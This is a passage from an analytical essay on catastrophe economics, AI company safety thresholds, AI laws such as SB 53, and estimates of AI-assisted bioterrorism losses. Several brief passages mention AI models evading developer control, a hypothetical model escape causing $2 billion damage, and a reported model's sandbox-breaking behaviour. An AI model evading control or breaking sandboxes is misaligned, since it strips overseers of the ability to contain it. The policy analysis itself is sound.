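This evidence is less reassuring than he suggests. His formula appears to use the exponent of the probability density, which is 1 less than the exponent of the exceedance curve, but his estimates are for the exceedance curve. With this corrected, the average becomes infinite once η reaches the exceedance curve's exponent. For the very largest declines he found exponents of about 2.3, within the range of 2 to 5 that economists use for η. The declines are also national, so countries that collapsed could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid, which would be much harder in a global collapse.

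Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the formula, but Weitzman had anticipated this reply. Limiting the loss replaces infinity with a large number that depends on the limit, much as the expected loss in the earlier example doubled when the largest possible loss rose from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their particular mathematical form.

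Nordhaus also suggests checking whether including rarer events changes the decision. An engineer deciding how far from a fault line to allow buildings can start with earthquakes that have a 1 percent yearly probability, then add those with a probability of 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. If the safe distance settles at around 100 metres, the rarest earthquakes don't matter much for the decision. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the answer depends on events that nobody has data for, and the engineer should say so instead of reporting a single best distance.

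### Why several catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

Martin and Pindyck show that a government facing many possible catastrophes can go wrong by running every programme whose benefit exceeds its cost, if the programmes are large. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each will halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35 percent of consumption, now and later. Consumption today is 1, η is 2, and there is no discounting, so total utility is −1/*C* for today plus −1/*C* for the future, where *C* is consumption in each period.

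| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society would be willing to give up 40 percent of its consumption to avert either catastrophe alone, so each programme, at a cost of 35 percent, is worth funding when considered by itself. But the best choice is to avert only one, because paying for the first programme makes people poorer, and giving up another 35 percent then hurts them more. They would give up 60 percent to avert both, which is less than the 80 percent obtained by adding the two separate figures.

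The threat of one catastrophe also raises the value of averting the other. People would give up 33 percent of their consumption to avert a catastrophe if it were the only one coming, but 40 percent to avert the same one if both were coming. The other catastrophe would leave them poorer, so they would value what remained more.

Choosing which catastrophes to avert generally requires comparing every possible combination of programmes, because ranking them and starting with the best can give the wrong answer. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes, in which averting the first has by far the largest benefit. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first, but the best choice overall is to avert the other two and leave the first. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* reproduces their results for seven threats, including a deadly virus, nuclear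 terrorism and floods. The set worth averting changes with the values chosen for risk aversion and patience.

The same problem arises when many small programmes add up. Suppose society faces a long list of catastrophes, and averting each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent. With η at 2, society should avert 17 of them, which would take nearly a quarter of its consumption. With η at 4, it should avert only six. Higher risk aversion reduces the number here because it increases the welfare lost by paying for the programmes, while the example holds the value of averting each catastrophe fixed.

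For most spending decisions, the effect is tiny. Fan and colleagues put the expected loss from pandemics at 0.6 percent of world income. With η at 2, if a programme worth that much went ahead, the next one's benefit would have to exceed its cost by only about 0.6 percent to be worthwhile. Governments can safely judge a $10 billion programme by itself, but they should assess proposals together if each would take several percent of national income, such as rebuilding an entire energy system.

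### Fixed limits on tolerable risk

Regulators often use a fixed limit, called a risk threshold, instead of a cost-benefit test. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which oversees dangerous workplaces, regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, whatever it would cost to reduce. It has also proposed that the yearly chance of an accident killing 50 or more people should not exceed 1 in 5,000. This second limit is a single point that a plant's exceedance curve must stay below.

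The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 2,500 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 50 people, and a new safety system costing $1 million a year would halve the risk. The system would prevent an average of 0.01 deaths a year, a benefit worth $141,000 at the US health department's central VSL. It fails the cost-benefit test, but the plant can't meet the limit without it. Now suppose the risk is already 1 in 10,000, and an extra inspection costing $10,000 a year would halve it. The inspection passes the cost-benefit test because the deaths it prevents are valued at about $35,000 a year, but the plant already meets the limit without it.

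The strongest reason for a limit is fairness. A cost-benefit test adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, so a plant that earns its owners enough money can pass even if it puts its neighbours in serious danger. The case for a limit is much weaker when a government is protecting its own citizens from floods at their own expense, and spending whatever it takes to meet one may use up money that would save more lives elsewhere. British regulators combine the two approaches by requiring a company whose risk is already below the limit to reduce it further, unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

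A limit also avoids some of the trouble with heavy tails. In the earlier example, the chance of a loss above $1 trillion ranged from 0.5 to 2 percent, depending on the exponent, and did not depend on the largest possible loss. The expected annual loss varied more and depended on both. But this advantage disappears at higher thresholds. The chance of a loss above $10 trillion varied almost twentyfold, so a regulator could hardly tell whether an activity met a limit on that chance.

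Limits also need a rule for adding up risks across companies. If ten companies each keep their chance of causing a trillion-dollar loss just within a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, and their risks are independent, the public faces a chance of about 1 in 1,000 a year. A limit needs to specify a probability as well as a size of loss, since almost any large industrial activity has some tiny chance of causing a very large loss.

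## Damage thresholds in AI company policies and AI laws

Some AI companies have promised that if a model gains certain dangerous abilities, they will add strong safeguards and delay the model if necessary. Karnofsky calls such abilities tripwires. When he wrote about them in December 2024, companies had published lists of tripwires without explaining their choices. He proposed choosing tripwires partly by how much damage each ability could lead to.

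### Karnofsky's damage criteria

Karnofsky looked for threats with a "nontrivial likelihood" of a catastrophe that costs society more than $100 billion, or a "substantial likelihood" of one that costs more than $10 billion. He gave no probabilities for either phrase. If the first means 1 percent a year and the second means 10 percent, both thresholds imply an expected loss of at least $1 billion a year.

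These figures rest on his test that safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost. Suppose a new model has a 1 percent chance each year of contributing to a $100 billion catastrophe, and safeguards would cut that to 0.4 percent. They would prevent an average of $600 million in damage a year. If they cost $200 million to run, and users lose $300 million in benefits because the model refuses some harmless requests, the safeguards pass the test. If they also delay the model at a cost to users of $2 billion, they fail. With the same probabilities, safeguards against a $1 trillion catastrophe would prevent an average of $6 billion in damage a year and pass even with the delay.

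Safeguards can require substantial extra computing. New monitoring at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Karnofsky left out threats that companies can remove quickly and cheaply, since they should do that anyway. He also left out abilities that seemed unlikely to appear soon. That left six abilities. One was guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, for which he thought damage in the trillions of dollars was plausible. He thought the case for very high damage was weaker for AI that finds software flaws.

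Karnofsky and several collaborators made rough estimates of the damage from each threat, with and without safeguards. The paper gives only brief reasons for its conclusions, so readers can't check why these six abilities passed and others failed. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic, an AI company, and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. It is hard to say which way this would bias him, because strict tripwires would cost both companies money but could cost competitors with fewer safety staff even more.

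### How AI companies define severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a higher threshold than Karnofsky's. It defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". OpenAI tracks a danger most closely if AI could plausibly cause harm on this scale and the company can test for the relevant ability. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, which would probably exclude fraud that costs $20 billion a year, even though the total would reach $200 billion in a decade.

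OpenAI uses the dollar figure to help decide which dangers to track, but capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, determine when safeguards are required. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before releasing such a model. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

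In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. That dollar figure is at least 200 times lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the two documents describe the dangerous cyber and biological abilities in almost the same words.

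This suggests that the dollar figures have had little effect on where OpenAI sets its capability thresholds. A more charitable explanation is that an ability sufficient for a $1 billion attack may also be sufficient for a far larger one, so one threshold can serve for both. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right unless OpenAI publishes its damage estimates.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates back to 2023, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it gave the rating because Astra, with the right tools and access,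 can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave a second model the same rating in November.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. The first version, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. It also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic released a new version, which it describes as voluntary (Anthropic 2026). The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and relies heavily on published risk reports, with provisions for outside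 review.

The February version has no threshold for cyberattacks, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out. Its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons refers to damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19, so it covers losses well above a trillion dollars.

Other companies avoid dollar figures. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a cyber threshold for models that help attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it does not define "severe". Meta's 2025 framework, which partly inspired OpenAI's criteria, starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, but assigns them no dollar values.

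Vague wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The scores measure what companies put in writing, so a company could be more careful in practice than its score suggests.

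### What the laws count

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident.

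The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

These details exclude some very costly events. Suppose a criminal gang shuts down a payments company with advice from an AI model, and shops lose $5 billion in sales. The attack probably falls outside the definition, because people directed it and lost sales are not clearly damage to property. A hundred unrelated thefts of $50 million each would also cost $5 billion, but no single theft would be large enough to meet the threshold.

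Summaries of the law often omit such distinctions. OpenAI's governance framework, for instance, refers to more than 50 deaths, while the statute also counts serious injuries. An accident that killed 10 people and seriously injured 45 would meet the statute's casualty threshold but not the one in OpenAI's framework.

New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". That wording covers financial losses more clearly than California's does. Amendments brought the act close to California's definition, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The act takes effect in January 2027.

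An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a lower threshold of $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from certain crimes committed by a model. It also covered "mass casualties" from these causes, without giving a number. Damage from a series of cyberattacks could be added together, so several attacks of $100 million each might have reached the threshold.

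The table puts these figures on one scale.

| Document | Deaths and injuries | Dollars | Damage that counts | Single incident required | Share of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | Damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a model | No | 0.05% |
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Damage to or loss of property | Yes | 0.1% |
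| RAISE Act as first passed | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Damage to rights in money or property | No | 0.1% |
| RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | 0.1% |
| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | Property damage or losses | Yes | 0.1% |
| Karnofsky | No separate figure | $10 billion or $100 billion, depending on likelihood | Total damage to society | Yes, one catastrophe | 1% or 10% |
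| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | Economic damage | Not stated | 20% or more |

Each pair of figures implies a rough exchange rate between people and money. In SB 53, $1 billion for 50 people works out to $20 million per person, near the top of the range that the US health department uses for the value of a statistical life. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, $200 billion for 2,000 people works out to $100 million per person.

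OpenAI's definition can therefore include one event but exclude another with a larger total loss. An attack that kills 2,000 people and does no other damage counts as severe harm, with a loss of about $28 billion at the health department's central value of $14.1 million per death. If an attack kills 500 people and destroys $100 billion of property, the loss is about $107 billion, but it meets neither part of the definition. A threshold for total loss would avoid this, though everyone would have to agree on a value per death.

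### Why the legal figures are a thousand times lower

A billion dollars is a low threshold for a catastrophe. Climate Central counts an average of about ten American weather disasters a year since 1980 that cost at least that much. The NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10 billion, and COVID-19 cost trillions.

The low figure makes more sense given what the laws require. If a developer spends $10 million a year on writing a safety framework and reporting incidents, and this cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident by one percentage point, it prevents $10 million in expected damage and breaks even. Delaying a valuable model might cost $10 billion. That would not be worthwhile just to prevent one $1 billion incident, but it could be if it cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than one percentage point.

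This explanation doesn't work as well for SB 1047. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a much heavier duty than publishing a framework, yet its dollar threshold was half of SB 53's. Its drafters may have thought that a company should not release a model likely to cause $500 million in damage, regardless of the record of past disasters.

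A damage threshold in a law is also a minimum, so a law that applies above $1 billion covers trillion-dollar catastrophes too. Raising the minimum to $1 trillion could leave out much of the expected damage. If losses follow the Pareto distribution described earlier, with an exponent of 1 and a largest possible loss of $100 trillion, those between $1 billion and $1 trillion account for about 55 percent of the expected damage from all losses above $1 billion. Nobody knows whether AI disasters will follow this pattern, but the smaller ones would be unimportant only if the distribution had a heavier tail.

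Smaller incidents can also reveal problems before a larger one happens. If a model escapes its developer's control and causes $2 billion in damage, regulators will want to know before a more capable model does the same, but they would get no warning from a law that required reports only of trillion-dollar events.

A single low damage threshold treats very different risks alike. Under SB 53, a developer whose model could cause $2 billion in damage has much the same duties as one whose model could cause $2 trillion, even though the second risk justifies spending up to a thousand times as much on prevention if the probabilities are equal. Company policies partly address this with levels such as High and Critical. A law could similarly add stronger duties at $100 billion and $1 trillion.

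### From a limit on risk to a limit on ability

A dollar figure limits only the size of a harm, while a risk threshold can also limit its probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

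Koessler and her co-authors consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because harm is what matters, and a capability leads to harm only if someone uses it harmfully and defences fail. But testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating how much damage will follow. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

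Suppose a company will accept a rise of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a cyberattack that causes $100 billion in damage. Suppose also that experts believe ten groups a year will attempt such an attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so the chance is already about 0.1 percent a year. If the number of groups stays the same, the company would accept a model that at most doubles each group's chance of success, to 2 in 10,000.

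The company then needs a test that shows when a model would do that. If experts judge that a group's chance doubles once a model can complete 12 of 20 practice attacks on its own, the company sets its capability threshold at 12. Its staff can then count how many practice attacks each new model completes, instead of estimating the risk from scratch.

The threshold is only as reliable as the estimates used to set it. If the model's availability leads another ten groups to try, the yearly chance rises to 0.2 percent even if the model makes none of them more skilled. That would use up the company's whole allowance, and a threshold of 12 would be too high. But if effective safeguards reliably stop the model from helping attackers, it adds less risk than its test score would indicate.

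Anterola and colleagues use risk models of cyberattacks to inform where capability thresholds should be and what auditors should check, but not to decide whether a company may release a model. Koessler and her co-authors think risk thresholds should play a more direct role if estimates become reliable. They also argue that regulators should ultimately set these thresholds. This seems right, since the public bears most of the damage from a catastrophe while the company receives the profits.

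### Should numerical limits bind companies?

Existing thresholds are hard to compare, which is one reason to want numbers. Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, while DeepMind's depends on the additional harm it is expected to cause, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not DeepMind's. Companies also often rely on private tests, which outsiders can't repeat. If one company adopts an easier test, its competitors come under pressure to do the same. Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum and a shared way to measure it, though companies could still be stricter.

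Stelling and colleagues add that every company accepts some level of risk when it chooses its safeguards, even if it never states that level. If the company states a number, outsiders can criticise the choice and notice if the company later weakens it. This matters now because OpenAI is rewriting its framework while its models are crossing the thresholds. Anyone could see a change from "hundreds of billions of dollars" to "trillions", but a company that uses only the word "severe" can accept more risk without editing the document.

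The main objection to damage thresholds is that nobody can estimate these risks well enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best method. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term.

Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident by listing the ways pumps, valves and operators can fail, giving each failure a probability, and combining the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues explain that this works because engineers can specify most failures in advance. A general-purpose AI model can do many more things than a reactor, in settings its developer didn't foresee. Experts disagree about which paths to disaster are likely and how probable each step is.

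Anterola and colleagues, who support numerical limits, describe the values in their cyber model as illustrative and found the evidence on biological risks too thin to support any numerical limit. A binding limit based on such estimates could stop a safe model or permit a dangerous one. It could also encourage a company that builds its own risk model to choose assumptions that lower its estimates. In the example with ten groups of attackers, assuming five instead would halve the estimated risk.

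This is a strong objection to relying on a single estimate, but a weaker one to having a limit. Suppose the limit is a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a $100 billion loss. If credible estimates for a model range from 0.01 to 1 percent, the limit can't be used to decide whether to release it. If they range from 0.5 to 10 percent, the model exceeds the limit on every estimate, even though the highest is twenty times the lowest. A regulator could rely on capability thresholds in the first case and require stronger safeguards in the second. The estimates should come from several independent groups to make the process harder to manipulate.

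A company that decides whether a risk is "severe" without using numbers still has to guess about attackers, defences and damage, but it can keep the guess to itself. Publishing a range and the assumptions behind it would at least let other experts find the mistakes.

Companies currently have little reason to volunteer precise limits. Under SB 53, a developer can be liable for up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Proving that a company exceeded a 0.1 percent limit is much easier than proving that it accepted an "unacceptable" risk, so promising a number increases a company's legal risk. If lawmakers want comparable limits, they will probably have to require every large developer to publish one.

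## AI-assisted biological attacks compared with pandemic losses

COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars, so a deliberately released pathogen could too. Karnofsky made this comparison when considering AI that could advise someone with a college education but little experience in biology. Few people have the skills to make a biological weapon, and very few of them would want to. An AI adviser could give those skills to many more people, including some who want to make such a weapon.

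The losses from COVID-19 show how much damage a virus can do once it has spread around the world. They say nothing about how likely AI is to help cause such a pandemic, which requires several steps:

1. AI increases the number of people able to make and release a dangerous pathogen.
2. Some of those people try.
3. Some attempts end in the release of a working pathogen.
4. The pathogen spreads widely instead of dying out.

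COVID-19 informs only the size of the loss after the last step.

### An illustrative calculation

The inputs here are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates. Suppose AI gives another 1 million people some chance of carrying out such an attack, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of trying in a given year, for an average of one attempt every ten years. If a tenth of attempts lead to a release, and a tenth of releases cause a pandemic, AI adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic. If such a pandemic costs $10 trillion, the additional expected loss is $10 billion a year.

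The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Ten times lower | Starting value | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whom AI makes capable | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Share who try each year | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Attempts that lead to a release | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Releases that cause a pandemic | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Loss from the pandemic | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $100 trillion |
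| **Expected yearly loss if one input changes** | **$1 billion** | **$10 billion** | **$100 billion** |

The inputs are multiplied together, so a tenfold error in any of them changes the expected loss tenfold. If two of them are each ten times too high, the true expected loss is only $100 million a year. The estimate of how many people would attempt an attack could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so it matters much more than whether COVID-19 cost the world $10 trillion or $20 trillion.

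### What AI adds to a beginner's ability

The best evidence on the first step comes from a randomized trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks approximate the laboratory work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but they use a virus that does not cause disease. Half the participants could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters.

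Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and usually got further before failing. When the researchers later pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

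Many people had expected more from the models because of their strong scores on biology tests. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and the researchers suspect that beginners struggled to recognise mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers provided a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would face more obstacles, but might have more experience, more time or a better model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

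AI companies have released much stronger models since then. OpenAI treats all three versions of GPT-5.6 as "High" in biological and chemical risk. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes new tests of the later model's scientific ability. One uses 21 unpublished results to test whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms the model can carry out alone.

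Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, had not crossed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. According to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders gave no team using the model more than 3 out of 10 for the feasibility of its plan. But they estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that it is unclear what score would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic also changed the threshold this year, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so its decisions before and after the change may not be comparable.

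OpenAI's rating is about help with known threats and Anthropic's is about new ones, so the two companies' findings do not conflict. Neither finding gives the probability of an attack. Most of the evidence comes from tasks done on computers, and Hong and colleagues found that good performance on such tasks may not help a beginner much in a laboratory.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the widely available version of the same model, blocks most biology research tasks. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A would-be attacker may therefore get much less help than the tests suggest, unless they find a way around these restrictions.

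### How many people would try

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) models attacks by individuals and very small groups. He estimates that about 89,000 people could already make and release a virus capable of causing an epidemic, if such a virus exists and they could identify it. That number would rise to 981,000 if AI could teach the laboratory work to another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates and help them plan an attack.

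The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the estimated risk grows only sevenfold. Righetti assumes that people with doctorates in laboratory biology are several times more likely to attempt an attack than the graduates whom AI would make capable, partly because biologists are more aware of the possibility. He also assumes that graduates become twice as likely to try once AI improves their chances of success. AI could therefore increase both the number of capable people and the likelihood that they try.

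These rates are very uncertain. One database has 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and only about two seem comparable to an attempt at an epidemic. Records also miss plots that the police stopped quietly or that the plotters abandoned. For trained biologists, Righetti's central estimate is 0.3 attempts per million people a year, with a range from 0.03 to 3.

Most terrorists have little reason to choose a disease that spreads, because it could kill their own supporters and bombs are easier to make. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the researcher David Manheim, who says the first question about terrorism should be "why there is so little of it". But a lone attacker may have no supporters to protect, and some doomsday cults have wanted to kill indiscriminately.

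University of Cambridge research found that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots, including to design explosive devices, according to the Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). This shows that some terrorists will ask AI for help with weapons, though not that they would choose a pathogen.

Companies can also look for attempts among their own users. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days, a rate of more than 400 a year. Anthropic could not tell whether the users meant harm, and those in its published case studies were working scientists, so counting every effort as an attempted attack would be a serious mistake.

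### Forecasts of the yearly risk

Forecasters can estimate the chance of an epidemic directly instead of multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

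The institute later surveyed 77 forecasters about Hong and colleagues' trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues defined the event slightly more broadly, as a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. This definition includes accidental laboratory leaks, so part of the forecast risk has nothing to do with terrorism or AI.

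The median forecast was again 0.3 percent. Forecasters had expected 27 percent of the people with AI to complete the core tasks, more than five times the share who did. After they learned the result, the median forecast fell to 0.2 percent among those who answered a second time. Their median forecast was 0.7 percent if a later trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5 to 25 percent.

The table multiplies each increase in probability by the same $10 trillion loss. The dollar figures are illustrative, since none of these sources used that loss.

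| Source and assumption about AI | Yearly chance before | Yearly chance after | Additional expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI matches top virologists on a test | 0.3% | 1.5% | $120 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute: half of non-experts can make influenza | 0.3% | 1.25% | $95 billion |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.3% | 0.4% | $10 billion |
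| Parry and colleagues: a trial finds a fivefold effect | 0.3% | 0.7% | $40 billion |
| Righetti: more graduates can make a virus, and AI helps plan attacks | 0.15% | 1.05% | $90 billion |
| Righetti's expert and superforecaster reviewers: the same | 0.1% | 0.6% | $50 billion |

Righetti's event differs from the others because he counts only attacks by individuals and very small groups, but includes epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths. All the increases depend on AI having abilities that mid-2025 models did not show in the trial.

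The third row happens to match the illustrative calculation. Experts thought most of the increase would disappear if AI companies kept their models private and hard to misuse, and if companies that sell synthetic DNA checked customers and orders. On these figures, the two safeguards would be worth about $85 billion a year.

The Forecasting Research Institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists by April 2025, years earlier than most participants had expected. Yet forecasters in the later survey gave a median of 0.3 percent, so 1.5 percent should not be treated as the current risk. Differences in who took part may explain some of the gap, but passing the test probably also mattered less to the risk than the experts had supposed.

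Forecasters disagreed strongly, which the medians don't show. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of forecasts ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. If an outbreak caused a $10 trillion loss, the expected damage from all human-caused outbreaks would be between $500 million and $100 billion a year. Some experts are more alarmed. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told the Irish Times that a "societal-scale bioweapon incident" might happen within a year, though he gave no probability.

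### Choosing the loss

An outbreak could meet the forecasters' definition and still cost much less than COVID-19. At the OECD's global value of $2.7 million per death, 100,000 deaths amount to a loss of $270 billion. An estimate of the expected loss should use the average cost of outbreaks of every size rather than the cost of COVID-19.

Righetti assumes that attacks that kill at least 10,000 people kill 2.5 million on average. At the OECD's value per life, those deaths would be a loss of nearly $7 trillion, not counting lost output. An average loss of $10 trillion is therefore reasonable, even though the typical outbreak would be much smaller than COVID-19.

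His own estimate is that AI could add 12,000 expected deaths a year, worth about $100 billion. He values each death at about $8.75 million, an American figure. Using the OECD's global value would reduce the total to $32 billion. But he appears to subtract the median of one set of simulations from the median of another, and the averages would be higher because a few simulations have very high death tolls. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for such models, the averages would be about four times the medians, which would raise the $32 billion total to more than $100 billion.

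### When an attack would be worse than COVID-19

A disease that killed 2 percent of the world's population, about ten times the share that COVID-19 killed, would cause about 160 million deaths. At the OECD's value per life, the loss would be more than $400 trillion. That is over three years of world output, so the dollar figure is no longer very meaningful, but the harm would be far greater than that of COVID-19.

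Karnofsky thinks an engineered weapon could do much more damage than natural pandemics. The concern is greatest if AI helps discover new pathogens instead of only teaching people to make known ones. Righetti estimates that this would raise expected deaths from 14,000 to 50,000 a year. Unlike a natural pandemic, a successful attack might also inspire more attacks.

Forecasts provide some evidence against the most extreme losses. Righetti notes that forecasters, especially subject-matter experts, think human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100 million people are much less likely than past epidemics suggest. One possible reason is that such a disease would be very hard to design.

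### When an attack would do less damage

Many attacks would fail. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose sarin gas attack in Tokyo killed 13 people in 1995, had earlier released biological agents without causing any known deaths. Righetti estimates that even a working virus, once made and released, would have only about a 20 percent chance of killing more than 10,000 people. The virus might spread poorly, or health officials might contain it. An estimate that starts from COVID-19's losses leaves out these failures, because only outbreaks that spread widely are used as benchmarks.

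Better vaccines and earlier detection could also reduce the damage from an outbreak that does spread. Much of the output lost to COVID-19 was lost before vaccines were widely available, so a vaccine that arrived months sooner might prevent trillions of dollars in losses. AI could help with this too, so it could reduce pandemic losses as well as increase them.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping people build biological weapons. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, roughly $400 million in all. If AI adds $10 billion a year to expected pandemic losses, the lab would pay for itself by cutting that increase by 4 percent for one year. If AI adds only $100 million a year, the lab would have to prevent the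 entire increase for more than four years to break even, unless it also reduced the damage from natural pandemics.

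## AI-enabled cyberattacks compared with known cyber losses

Pandemics have cost trillions of dollars, but the most expensive cyberattack on record, NotPetya, did roughly $10 billion of damage in 2017. An AI-assisted attack would have to do a hundred times as much to reach a trillion. Cybercrime as a whole costs far more than NotPetya did, but that total comes from millions of separate thefts and break-ins.

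### The most expensive incidents

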